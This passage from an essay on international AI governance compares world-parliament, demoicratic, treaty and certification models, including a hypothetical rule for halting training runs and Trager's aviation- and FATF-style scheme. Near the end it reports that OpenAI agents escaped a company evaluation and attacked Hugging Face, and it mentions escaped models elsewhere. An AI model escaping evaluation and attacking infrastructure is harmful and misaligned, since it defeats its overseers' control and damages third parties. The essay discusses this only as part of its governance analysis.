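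Held's assembly would admit only democratic states, which avoids this but leaves out China, home to several leading AI developers. In *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), Archibugi and Held rejected a league of democracies because it might unite despotic governments and isolate the democratic movements inside their countries. Archibugi hopes instead that membership would encourage authoritarian states to democratise. Archibugi and Held also point out that world elections could represent refugees, minorities and people under authoritarian rule. That is probably the best reason for such a parliament, but it holds only if someone other than the authoritarian government runs the vote. Delegates from rigged elections could decide votes in an assembly that passed binding laws, though they would do limited harm in one that only debated.

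### Who would bring it about

In 2011 Archibugi and Held admitted that most proposals of the previous twenty years had come to nothing, and then considered which groups might want to change that. The world's poorest people would gain the most but are least able to make themselves heard. Trade unions are torn between protecting jobs at home and solidarity with workers abroad. The international federations of political parties command little loyalty from their members.

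Multinational companies have more influence, and Archibugi and Held thought some would support stronger common rules on matters such as telecommunications, technical standards and crime, but did not expect companies to campaign for global democracy. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description fairly well, since both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

Lupel was more pessimistic and argued that neither states nor peoples nor business had an immediate interest in making power above the state democratic, and that popular opinion was often more nationalist than elite opinion. Archibugi and Held disputed the last point, citing evidence that cosmopolitan values are as common among the public as among elites. But people who hold such values won't necessarily campaign for a parliament.

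They therefore expected a world assembly to begin as a forum for debate, without effective powers. The European Parliament began in much the same way. National parliaments appointed its members until 1979, and it gained real legislative power only later. Supporters of a UN parliamentary assembly add that the General Assembly could create one as a subsidiary body under Article 22 of the UN Charter, without amending the Charter.

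### Whether the world has a people

Many critics object that a world democracy would have no demos, because humanity lacks the common identity that Dahl and Miller thought helps voters accept defeat. Archibugi agrees that talk of a global demos is premature, but he argues that peoples and institutions help to create each other. Americans are one people today partly because colonists of different religions and backgrounds chose to fight for a common state.

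The example is less reassuring than he suggests, because the American union survived only through a civil war. Common institutions sometimes produce a people, but not reliably. Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union had them for about seventy years, with interruptions in the Yugoslav case, and broke up along national lines. Turnout in European elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2014, even as the parliament's powers grew, and recovered only to about 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024.

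The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that a public could form around a shared danger rather than a shared culture. In *Risk Society* (1986), he argued that hazards such as radiation cross borders and eventually reach even the people who profit from producing them. Because no one can escape these hazards alone, strangers have a reason to debate them together and to demand that someone answer for them. His later books applied this argument to the whole world.

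Chernobyl gives mixed support. West German authorities restricted milk and leafy vegetables because of the fallout, while French officials told people that no precautions were necessary. Yet the contrast also provoked distrust in France, where citizens set up an independent laboratory, CRIIRAD, to measure radioactivity. CRIIRAD looks like the beginning of Beck's public, though it worked mainly by putting pressure on a national government.

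A cross-border public can be very large and still have no institution to act through. On 15 February 2003 as many as 30 million people, by the estimate Lupel cites, marched on several continents against the planned invasion of Iraq, which began the following month. Held's supporters can say that a world assembly would have given those people a channel. But the marchers agreed with one another, and a legislature also needs people who will obey decisions they opposed. Shared fear is weaker evidence that people would do so, though it seems enough to sustain a demand for information, inspections and compensation.

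### Goodin on who gets a vote

Even with a willing public, democracy above the state needs a way to decide who can vote. Under the all-affected principle, each decision seems to need its own electorate. The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed a deeper problem in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2007). Nobody can draw up the electoral roll beforehand, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. For example, if the US Congress were deciding whether companies may test experimental agents on the open internet, few Australians would notice a ban, but many might suffer if Congress allowed the tests.

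To avoid this circularity, Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. This would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything, which he accepted as the principle's logical result but considered hardly practical. Alternatively, the law could limit what each state may do to outsiders, or require it to compensate those it harms.

Held would give a voice only to people whom a decision significantly affects, and would use standing institutions at a few fixed levels instead of assembling a new electorate each time. This is workable, though it gives many people a vote on matters that hardly concern them. Archibugi and Held suggest that a world assembly might recommend who should decide a disputed issue such as whaling, but they concede that this would be hard. Shareholders, workers, customers and citizens of oil-producing countries all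 have a stake in the oil industry, and there is no settled way to weigh their interests against each other. The same would be true of AI. Goodin's alternatives avoid the problem, because a court can identify the people an agent has harmed far more easily than an election official can list everyone it might harm.

### Habermas's three levels

In essays from 2004 onwards, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a division of tasks that depends less on a world public. At the top, a reformed United Nations would only prevent war and protect basic human rights. In the middle, the largest states and regional unions would negotiate on energy, the environment, finance and trade. They would reach compromises, since no world legislature could outvote them. Below them, states would keep their own constitutions.

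States would also keep their parliaments, courts, taxes, welfare systems, police and armed forces, and the world organisation would have to borrow troops from them. They would lose the freedom to start wars and to commit atrocities against their own people. Habermas later added a world assembly that would represent both citizens and states, because he thought each person had two legitimate interests. As a citizen of the world, a person wants equal treatment for everyone, but as a citizen of a particular state may also want to keep the rights and social protection that the state has already secured.

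Habermas replied to the demos objection that the top level needs only a thin agreement. People of very different cultures condemn aggressive war and mass killing, and he thought this shared moral reaction could support a body that did little more than prevent them. The middle level could draw its legitimacy from the governments and parliaments of the negotiating parties, where these were elected.

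Most AI oversight would fall to the middle level. A standard for testing agents trades safety against economic benefit, and people who all condemn mass murder may disagree about how much growth to give up to make it slightly less likely. Australia would have to bargain at that level alongside larger partners, and no one could overrule the United States or China if either refused. A model that could help build weapons of mass destruction comes closer to the top level's task of keeping the peace. Where officials draw the line between the two levels matters a great deal, because the organisation could use force against a state that refused only at the top level. Governments that wanted quick action would have an incentive to classify ordinary safety questions as security matters.

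The political theorist William Scheuerman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that Habermas's plan would amount to a world government whatever he called it. This seems too strong for an organisation without taxes or soldiers of its own. But Scheuerman has identified a real difficulty, because to restrain powerful states as reliably as weak ones, the organisation would need means that it does not control under Habermas's plan.

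### Kant and the lack of refuge

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. He granted that a republic of all nations was the rational choice, but because states would not accept one, he recommended a league that would prevent war and leave them independent.

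A world tyranny would also leave fugitives with no other country to flee to. Kant held that a country may turn a stranger away only if doing so does not destroy him, but this right helps a fugitive only if there is another country to reach. Even the stateless people whom Arendt described had places outside their persecutors' control, if they could get in.

Archibugi replies that cosmopolitan democracy is not world government. He wants voluntary alliances that members can leave, with coercive power shared among them and subject to courts. This answers Kant reasonably well, but it again gives a careless state the right to leave. Held's early version was more open to Kant's objection, because in 1995 he hoped that states would eventually transfer a growing share of their coercive power to regional and world bodies. By 2011 he and Archibugi were generally sceptical of strengthening coercive powers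 above the state and put more weight on law and reputation. Kant's warning applies much less to a court that commands no troops, but such a court also has fewer ways to make a powerful state comply.

### A world parliament or binding rules with courts

Held's conclusion combined enforceable law above the state with elections above the state, but either is possible without the other. People endangered by a foreign laboratory need a rule that binds the other state and somewhere to complain if that state breaks it, and neither requires a world election. The jurisdictional and incentive gaps, Goodin's alternatives and Kant's fear of concentrated power all support having the law without the elections. The lack of a world people is only a minor obstacle for a court that applies a short list of agreed rules.

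Archibugi himself accepts that at world level the rule of law can come before democracy. In liberal states, courts often preceded parliaments, and some worked without any power to enforce their judgments. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen proposed in 1944 to begin with a world court. Archibugi worries that judges without a democratic mandate could become a new aristocracy. Having national parliaments approve the rules would reduce that danger in democracies, but it would do little for people under autocratic rule.

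A parliament has a better claim than a court to decide rules that involve a choice of values, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit, because judges have no special right to make that choice for everyone. It is also the only one of these institutions that would give people under an unelected government their own representative. These are good reasons for an assembly that can question inspectors and publish what it learns, but they don't yet justify letting it legislate while most of its members might come from places without free elections.

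The record since 1990 also favours courts, though not by much. The main new institution was the International Criminal Court, and Archibugi and Held complained in 2011 that it had pursued mostly African suspects. It has since issued warrants for the leaders of Russia and Israel but has not been able to arrest them, and the United States has imposed sanctions on its judges. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its authority. Sixty-six had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction by 2011. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, after the case over its nuclear tests, and the United States ended its own in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it. China does not accept it either, so neither of the two countries with the most advanced AI developers is subject to the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

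An individual harmed from abroad has even fewer options. The European Court of Human Rights hears claims from individuals, and in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024) six young Portuguese people asked it to hold 33 countries responsible for climate change. The court dismissed the claims against the 32 countries other than Portugal because the applicants were not within their jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a broader view in a 2017 advisory opinion, which accepted that a state can owe duties to people abroad who are injured by pollution from its territory. An AI treaty meant to protect people in the Medicare patients' position would therefore need an express clause allowing them to bring a claim against the state where the developer works.

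## The case for shared rules made by separate democracies

Under an environmental convention that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden adopted in 1974, a Dane who suffers from a Swedish factory's pollution may challenge the factory before the Swedish courts or authorities, and claim compensation, on the same terms as a Swede. The four countries did not need to share a parliament or become one people to agree to this. Several political theorists think that democracies could handle many shared dangers in a similar way, by opening their institutions to each other's citizens and making common rules that each country has accepted.

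### Peoples who govern together

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis gave the idea its usual name, demoicracy, in a 2003 essay on the European Union's draft constitution. It means joint government by several peoples (demoi), each of which keeps its own democracy. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs had used the word in 1998 to criticise Europe for lacking a single people, but Nicolaïdis thought Europe was better off without one. She argued that Europe's peoples could govern jointly and stay distinct if they recognised each other's laws and ways of life. Defenders of the nation state and advocates of a federal Europe both assumed that a democracy needs one people, which is why Habermas and others wanted Europeans to develop a common identity.

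The European Court of Justice applied this kind of recognition to trade in 1979. West Germany had barred a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The court ruled that Germany should generally admit a drink lawfully made and sold in France. This approach works well for liqueur but would be dangerous for frontier AI, because a country that accepted every other country's safety approvals would be exposed to the least careful regulator among them.

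Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, developed the idea into a standard for judging institutions. They began with Dahl's account of how democracy changed when nation states replaced city-states. Citizens lost most of their direct say in decisions, but liberal constitutions later gave them rights against the government. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig expect a similar exchange above the nation state. Citizens would participate even less directly, but the constitution would protect whole peoples as well as individuals.

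They assume that national peoples will last, and cite figures from 2008 in support. Fewer than 15 per cent of the EU's population identified themselves only or mainly as European, while about 40 per cent identified only with their nation. Those who identified as European were mostly educated and well-off. Schools, parties and mass media keep renewing national loyalties and have no European equivalent.

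An LSE blog post sets out the main principles. Each people decides whether to join or leave, and must agree to the basic rules and any changes to them. Members do not discriminate against each other's citizens. Citizens and peoples have equal rights in lawmaking, so neither a chamber that represents individuals nor one that represents states may dominate. Most EU laws, for instance, need a majority in the elected parliament and the support of at least 55 per cent of member governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. An EU citizen who moves to another member state can vote there in local and European elections, though seldom in national ones. A right to vote after moving would be little use to a Medicare patient who has never lived in California. The Nordic right to bring a claim from home would help that patient more.

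Cheneval and Schimmelfennig derived their principles of demoicracy from what citizens of liberal democracies already expect of their own states, and only then assessed the EU. They did this to try to avoid the objection a sceptic might raise, that demoicracy is only a flattering name for the EU's lack of a people. They found that the EU's own institutions came fairly close to the standard and that the worst failings were inside member states, which applied the shared norms unevenly. But the theory depends heavily on one example, the EU, whose members are neighbours with decades of practice in making law together.

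### Bohman's transnational democracy

The American philosopher James Bohman also wanted many demoi, but he thought states were only one kind among several. *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), his summary of his theory, starts from freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power even when that person uses it kindly. A slave with an enlightened master may have considerable personal freedom but can only respond to what the master decides, whereas a citizen can also raise a new question and put it on the public agenda. Bohman calls this power the democratic minimum, and he thinks that being consulted or allowed to object falls short of it.

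Australia's parliament could question an OpenAI executive after the Medicare breach, but Australians had no way to put AI agent testing on the US Congress's agenda. By Bohman's standard, they were subject to domination in this respect and would remain so even if OpenAI behaved perfectly from then on.

Domination can also occur inside a democracy. American cities have only the powers that larger units of government allow them, and decisions made in their suburbs affect them. A city and its suburbs could be merged into a region, but the region would have neighbours too, and the same problem would recur. Bohman therefore gave up looking for the right size for a self-governing people. He wanted citizens of each unit to be able to put items on the other units' agendas and to claim the same rights at several levels, as Europeans can against both their own state and the EU.

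Bohman's proposal differs from Held's because it has no parliament at the top. It also differs from demoicracy, in which the American people could decline to join an agreement on AI. Bohman thinks a people's exclusive control of its own agenda may be the source of the problem when its decisions dominate others.

Bohman's standard fits the Australian complaint better, but he is much vaguer about institutions. He has high hopes for publics that form across borders, largely through the internet. These can raise an issue, but it is unclear which of them count as demoi or who would make Congress respond. American agencies already accept comments from foreigners on draft rules, which is a start, but the commenters are responding to an agenda someone else set. A right to petition a foreign regulator and receive a reasoned answer would come closer to what he wanted.

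### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

People also need a way to judge whether a particular international body deserves their support. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard based on legitimacy, which it defines as the right to rule. A legitimate body is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and people have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even if they dislike a particular rule. A body can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they refused to support any institution that fell short of it, nobody would be able to make the world more just.

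Buchanan and Keohane's standard has five main parts. One is that democratic states that respect their citizens' rights must continue to consent, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest that members might reaffirm the founding treaty from time to time. This requirement is a strong presumption with exceptions. For example, a democracy fighting an unjust war cannot make an international body illegitimate by objecting to the body's efforts to stop the war. Consent is not enough by itself, because a weak state may have no workable alternative to joining, officials remote from voters have wide discretion, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners.

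The body must also be minimally acceptable morally, meaning that it does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights. Buchanan and Keohane list these as physical security, liberty and subsistence. The list omits the rights to vote and speak, so a body could meet the requirement while damaging democratic rights. However, they argue that physical security requires due process where courts and police can coerce people. An AI authority that could have people arrested or close a laboratory would therefore owe the people affected a fair hearing, but the standard relies mainly on the member democracies to protect the rights to vote and speak.

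Comparative benefit requires an international body to provide something people could not otherwise get. Its claim to rule weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too disruptive. An AI agency that merely repeated the work of competent national regulators would fail this requirement.

An institution has integrity if its actions do not grossly depart from its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, under which Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614. More than half the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government, and the UN bodies in charge were accused of ignoring their own rules on accountability.

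Finally, the body must be open to correction. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it meets the other requirements unless it publicly explains its important decisions and gives its critics usable information. They must also be able to challenge its goals and whom it answers to. The World Bank, for instance, was highly accountable, but chiefly to its largest donors. If a body persistently withholds information, people may presume the worst, much as a used-car buyer does when the seller refuses to let a mechanic inspect the car.

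Openness is harder to require for AI, since details of a dangerous model could help someone misuse it. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions but set a high standard for them. An AI inspectorate could perhaps meet that standard by publishing its procedures, decisions and reasons, and showing the technical evidence only to judges and selected members of national parliaments.

They treat every requirement except consent as a matter of degree. A body that falls short on integrity might still be legitimate if it protects basic rights, could correct its failings and has no acceptable substitute.

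Global elections are not among the requirements. Like other critics of world democracy, Buchanan and Keohane point to undemocratic member states and the lack of a world public. They add that worthwhile elections need a free press, an active civil society and protection for minorities. If people refused to support any international body until all this existed, they would lose benefits that states cannot provide alone. Buchanan and Keohane think that, until then, public reasons and outside criticism can serve some of the values behind democracy.

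In *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*, Held and Maffettone reply that accountability, public debate and a hearing for affected people are democratic values, and that international bodies can pursue them without copying national elections. The disagreement is partly about words, but a hearing is weaker than a vote because officials can listen to objections and then ignore them.

### How outside rules might improve democracy at home

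Dahl feared that international bodies would take decisions away from citizens. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that these bodies can make national democracy work better. Democracies already limit what a majority can do at a given moment by handing some decisions to courts and central banks. Keohane and colleagues think this can help a people govern itself over the long run, and that international institutions can help in three similar ways.

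Shared rules can check special interests. When a policy benefits a few firms greatly and harms everyone else slightly, the firms organise and the public does not. In 1930 members of the US Congress traded votes to protect each other's industries, and tariffs reached record levels. A 1934 law let the president negotiate reciprocal tariff cuts, which gave exporters a reason to campaign against protection. AI has a similar imbalance, since a developer may gain billions from a weak safety rule while each citizen bears a small share of the risk. A treaty would also weaken the developer's best argument, that strict rules at home only help foreign rivals.

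International institutions can also protect minorities, because people facing a hostile majority at home can take their complaints to an outside court. They can improve deliberation too, by bringing in evidence and criticism from abroad. The UN's climate panel gives governments a common assessment of the science. The UN's new panel on AI could likewise give a parliament evidence that does not come from the companies it is trying to regulate.

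Keohane and colleagues admit that all this can reduce popular participation and that the net effect may be bad. They would not let an international elite, however well-intentioned, override what an informed public has repeatedly chosen while respecting rights. They expect better results where most members are well-functioning democracies and civil society groups take part.

Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, object that international organisations are highly political themselves, and doubt that they improve democratic procedure even when they make people better off. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik reply that limiting participation can make a system more representative by blocking powerful factions. Both could be right about different bodies. An international AI agency might free a parliament from the influence of its largest local company, but it would also give all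 the companies a single body to lobby.

### A rule to halt training runs

A hypothetical treaty among democracies could combine these protections. It would require each member to halt any training run on its territory that uses more than 10²⁷ FLOP (computer arithmetic operations) and lets the model act on the open internet. The run could resume once the national regulator confirmed that the model was contained. The treaty would last five years, and a member could leave on a year's notice.

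Parliamentary approval of treaties before ratification protects the right to be represented when governments make rules. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. In Australia, a parliamentary committee only examines treaties, so this right would have little protection unless the government added a vote. Parliament should also see the negotiating aims early, because by ratification it can usually only accept the text, attach conditions or refuse.

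The treaty binds states, so each member then passes a law that binds developers. This step protects people from penalties that no published law authorises. It also lets legislators settle matters that diplomats may have left vague, such as who may enter a data centre and whether a company gets compensation for a mistaken halt. Legislators can protect free speech by specifying that the law stops a computation but doesn't prevent anyone from publishing research or criticising the regulator.

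Judicial review protects the right to challenge public power, so a company could contest a halt by arguing that its run was below the threshold or that the regulator had ignored evidence. A court might reasonably keep the halt in force while it heard the case, because a company can resume a run halted by mistake, but an escaped model may be impossible to recover. The law could also let people challenge a regulator for failing to act, and if it followed the Nordic example, an Australian could do so in an American court.

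Whether a court will review a decision can depend on who made it. After September 2001 the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists. As Keohane and colleagues recount, a European court at first deferred to the Council when the Council's own committee had listed the suspects. But in December 2006 it annulled a listing that the EU had made under a different resolution, because that resolution left the choice of names to states. A higher European court rejected the earlier deference in 2008. A treaty on AI would avoid much of this trouble if it defined the class of dangerous runs and let national regulators decide when to halt one, subject to review by national courts.

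A court might also find that the rule itself violates the constitution. The government would then have to change the law, seek an amendment to the treaty or leave it. Until then, it might be unable to obey both the court and the treaty. Judicial review protects rights partly because it can put a country in breach of a treaty.

Periodic renewal protects later voters' right to reconsider the rules. It also lets members update the computing threshold, which becomes too lax as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If members want a committee to adjust the threshold between renewals, national parliaments should be able to object. Under a similar EU procedure, the European Commission must usually reconsider a draft law if national parliaments with a third of the allotted votes complain that it breaches subsidiarity. Parliaments gathered enough votes only three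 times in the procedure's first ten years, so a right to object may achieve little unless they have the staff and time to use it.

The right to leave lets a people withdraw its consent altogether, provided that parliament, and not only the executive, controls the decision. A large training run usually takes months, so requiring a year's notice would stop most governments from leaving to save a run already in progress, but not from preparing the next one.

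### The cost of a right to leave

If ten members must each vote to renew, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten stay is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). At 98 per cent each, it is about 82 per cent. These figures hold only if the members decide independently, but in practice one departure would probably encourage others.

Some of these losses would come from delay or a crowded parliamentary timetable rather than opposition. Each country could instead remain a member unless its parliament voted to leave, with a compulsory debate and vote every five years. Voters would keep their power to reconsider, and inaction would no longer end a country's membership. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more stable but ended any scheduled decision on whether it should continue.

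The right to leave is also most valuable to the country whose departure would do the most damage. An American departure might make the treaty nearly useless, whereas a country with no large data centres could leave with little effect on the risk. Buchanan and Keohane observe that weak democracies often lose too much by staying out of international bodies, while powerful ones can generally do without them.

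Trade penalties would discourage withdrawal from the treaty, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that consent justifies little unless it is substantially voluntary. Penalties severe enough to keep a reluctant democracy in the treaty would weaken the claim that its people had agreed to the rules. A modest penalty and a long notice period seem easier to defend, though some risk of withdrawal would remain.

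### Governments that nobody elected

Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig (2015), in *Demoi-cracy in the European Union*, say that demoicracy properly applies to a polity of democratic states. If a government does not answer to its people, its signature does not show whether they agree. Buchanan and Keohane go further, arguing that a state that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject requiring every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto.

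Other countries may need the Chinese government's agreement for safety, even though that agreement cannot count as the consent of the Chinese people. They would have to justify that part of the arrangement by its benefits and its respect for basic rights. They could probably justify a duty to halt very large training runs on these grounds, but perhaps not a duty to register everyone who works on advanced models, since an authoritarian government could use the register against independent researchers.

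Democracies could therefore have two agreements. Among themselves they would have parliamentary votes, access to each other's courts and shared lawmaking, while a narrower treaty with China would cover only halts and verification. Chinese citizens would gain some safety from the treaty but no new say in decisions. China's national steps would also protect other countries less, because a Chinese court is unlikely to make the government stop a run that its leaders want. The other members would need their own evidence that the run had stopped.

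## The case for national licensing under international certification

When a national regulator decides whether a training run is safe, other countries need a way to judge whether that regulator is competent and honest. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international body assess how well each state regulates its own companies, instead of sending foreign inspectors into those companies. States that passed would trade in AI only with each other. An AI company would normally answer only to its own country's officials and courts, and the outside pressure would fall on the state. Robert Trager is a political scientist at Oxford, and two of his eleven co-authors worked at Microsoft.

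### Licences, certificates and trade

The scheme begins with a national law that requires three licences. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a company would tell its national regulator how it planned to train the model, with what data and on which chips. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the model's dangers, and the regulator would control access to the finished model and require protection against theft. A company that trained large models would also need a licence for the company itself, which would depend on its security and record of obeying the rules.

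Operators of large data centres would need the third licence, and could lose it if they rented computing power to an unlicensed company or project. They would have to account for every advanced chip they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. A developer that tried to avoid the regulator would therefore have trouble finding enough chips.

Trager and colleagues also wanted legislators to penalise companies for irresponsible development, because many victims would struggle even to show that they had a right to sue under existing American law. An American liability law would help a Medicare patient only if it covered people injured abroad.

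An International AI Organization would write minimum standards together with national regulators and companies. It would then certify each state that had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues limited the scheme to civilian AI, leaving out systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because they expected arms control to be slower and harder. A government could avoid the standards by moving a risky project into its defence ministry.

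Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and could also withhold advanced chips and models from them. The import ban would cost an uncertified country money, while the export ban would limit what its developers could build. The export ban probably matters more for safety, because a developer cannot easily train a more dangerous agent without new chips. Under an import ban alone, the developer's agents could still reach websites in countries that refuse to buy from it.

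International penalties are often weak because each government would rather let another one impose them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. The restrictions would then apply by default, and governments wanting to avoid them would have to cooperate to change the rules. This stronger version would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left, a series of others could follow.

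The import rule is also very broad, since it would cover any goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified state. Inspecting a finished car, for example, would not show which AI model an engineer used to design it. A ban limited to models, chips and rented computing would be far easier to enforce and would hurt fewer people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### Why national regulators would deal with the firms

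The main reason for keeping international staff out of the most advanced companies is to protect the companies' secrets. An inspector who examines a frontier model thoroughly may learn the algorithms and training methods behind it and could pass them to a rival state. Trager and colleagues cite the belief that some countries used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to discover nuclear secrets. In their scheme, only the national regulator would see a company's secrets, and the international body would examine the regulator's work.

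Some technical knowledge would still have to reach the international body. To set a sensible computing threshold, for example, its staff must know how efficient the best algorithms have become. They could perhaps estimate this without seeing the algorithms, from the computing developers used and their models' test scores. Otherwise a state might recommend a standard and withhold the technical explanation, much as governments give the IAEA conclusions from intelligence while protecting their sources. Unexplained advice would leave a parliament with little to debate, and Trager and colleagues concede that it is less persuasive.

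National courts can also review a national regulator's decisions. If international inspectors had the legal immunity that international bodies usually have, a company could not sue them for a mistake. A national regulator can respond quickly to a violation, whereas a violation that the IAEA reports may go to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

Smaller states may not have engineers who can test a frontier model. The international organisation would monitor such a state's companies directly if the state asked, while the state kept the power to penalise them. This would spare poorer countries the cost of building an agency and might reassure their trading partners. Trager and colleagues recall a comparison by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that an inspection notice in a lift would be less credible if the building's owner had done the inspection.

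A state that used the service for years might have no inspectors of its own left, and would then find it hard to stop using the service. Its law should at least make the national regulator responsible for every decision that rests on the organisation's findings, so that companies and citizens have someone to sue. Trager and colleagues also mention that certified states could make this monitoring a condition of trade, which they expect to be controversial. Such a condition would leave states little choice about using the service.

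### What the 2023 thresholds would catch

Trager and colleagues gave two thresholds as examples: 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. A leading chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training might use 40 per cent of that, because chips sit idle while data moves between them. A thousand chips would then perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach the model threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

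The two thresholds match fairly well at that speed, but a smaller data centre can do the same run over a longer period. With 500 chips it would take 58 days. A centre with 999 chips, which would need no licence, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than twelve times the threshold for a model. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the data centre's operator would have no duty to report the run, so the regulator would depend on the developer to come forward.

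The largest models had already passed the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP when the proposal appeared. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. These estimates are 20 and 500 times the threshold. They are rough because developers seldom publish their totals. Later runs may well have been larger. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 40 years on a thousand 2023 chips and about five months on 100,000.

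A law passed today with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP might require licences for many fairly ordinary models. Legislators have chosen higher thresholds, 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. But if better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Raising the threshold spares ordinary companies, but it can also leave a dangerous ability unregulated once it takes less computing to produce. Trager and colleagues accepted that someone would have to keep adjusting the threshold, and that person would in effect decide which companies need permission to work.

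### How certification works in aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues borrowed from three existing bodies that assess states and cannot punish companies. Other governments or businesses then penalize states that receive a bad assessment.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for air safety, audits how governments oversee their airlines and airports, and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses foreign regulators against the same standards and can restrict flights by their countries' airlines. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Because the FAA was judging Mexico's regulator, the restriction applied even to well-run Mexican airlines.

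Other countries use ICAO's standards in a similar way. China, for example, recognises foreign aircraft and crew certificates only if the requirements behind them meet the ICAO minimum. States that fail an audit can get help as well as penalties. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to give training.

Merchant ships sail under the flag of a state, which is responsible for their safety. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits whether states carry out its rules, but it cannot detain a ship. Port authorities can inspect a ship, detain it or refuse it entry, and they may look harder at ships flagged by a state with a poor record. Even a ship that has called at a non-compliant country's port can face costly delays at its next port.

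Customs officers cannot stop an AI service that customers use over the internet. To keep one out, a government would have to block network traffic or forbid local customers to pay for it. Blocking would restrict what people can read and write, and authoritarian governments use the same technique against their critics. Democracies would do better to act against payments, cloud contracts and large business customers, though some people would still find a way to use the service.

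The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) combats money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 without a treaty, through a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its assessors examine a country's laws and use eleven defined outcomes to judge whether the laws work. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a grey list and the worst on a black list.

Trager (2026), writing in Foreign Affairs on 3 December, explains why banks take these lists seriously. FATF members must apply extra scrutiny to dealings with black-listed countries, and a bank that mishandles a risky client may face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars. Many banks therefore stop doing business in those countries. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Some governments, however, have used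 those standards as a pretext to restrict charities.

The banks' caution makes the penalty heavier than governments formally require. If an AI body listed a country, cloud companies and chip makers might be similarly cautious and refuse to serve even a university or hospital whose work posed no danger. Anyone refused could seldom challenge the listing, because an international body would have listed the country and a private company would have chosen to refuse them.

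### The proposals of 2026

Trager now thinks a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development is unlikely in the near term, but that governments could set up a standards body within months through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. His article begins with an attack on Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, by OpenAI's agents after they escaped from a company evaluation. The body he proposes might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and might require outside monitoring and safety tests. AI systems could develop their own successors only under strict supervision, and people would have to be able to stop them.

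This proposal gives the international body somewhat more direct contact with companies than the 2023 proposal did. There would still be no foreign inspectors, but the body could receive data from companies that supply computing power to frontier models, and leading developers could agree to share information with it directly. This would make it harder for a government to conceal lax regulation. It would also weaken the original protection for secrets, because some company information could reach the body without passing through the national regulator.

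Trager argues that adoption of the standards would be easy to check, since anyone can read American laws and executive orders. Reading them would confirm that the standards had been adopted but reveal little about whether officials apply them. FATF assesses results for this reason, and the 2023 proposal would have done so too.

He expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do. Those partners have leverage because the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Germany supplies precision optics, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan provide materials for chips. But an export ban would also hurt the companies that sell these goods, and these countries depend on the United States for the leading models.

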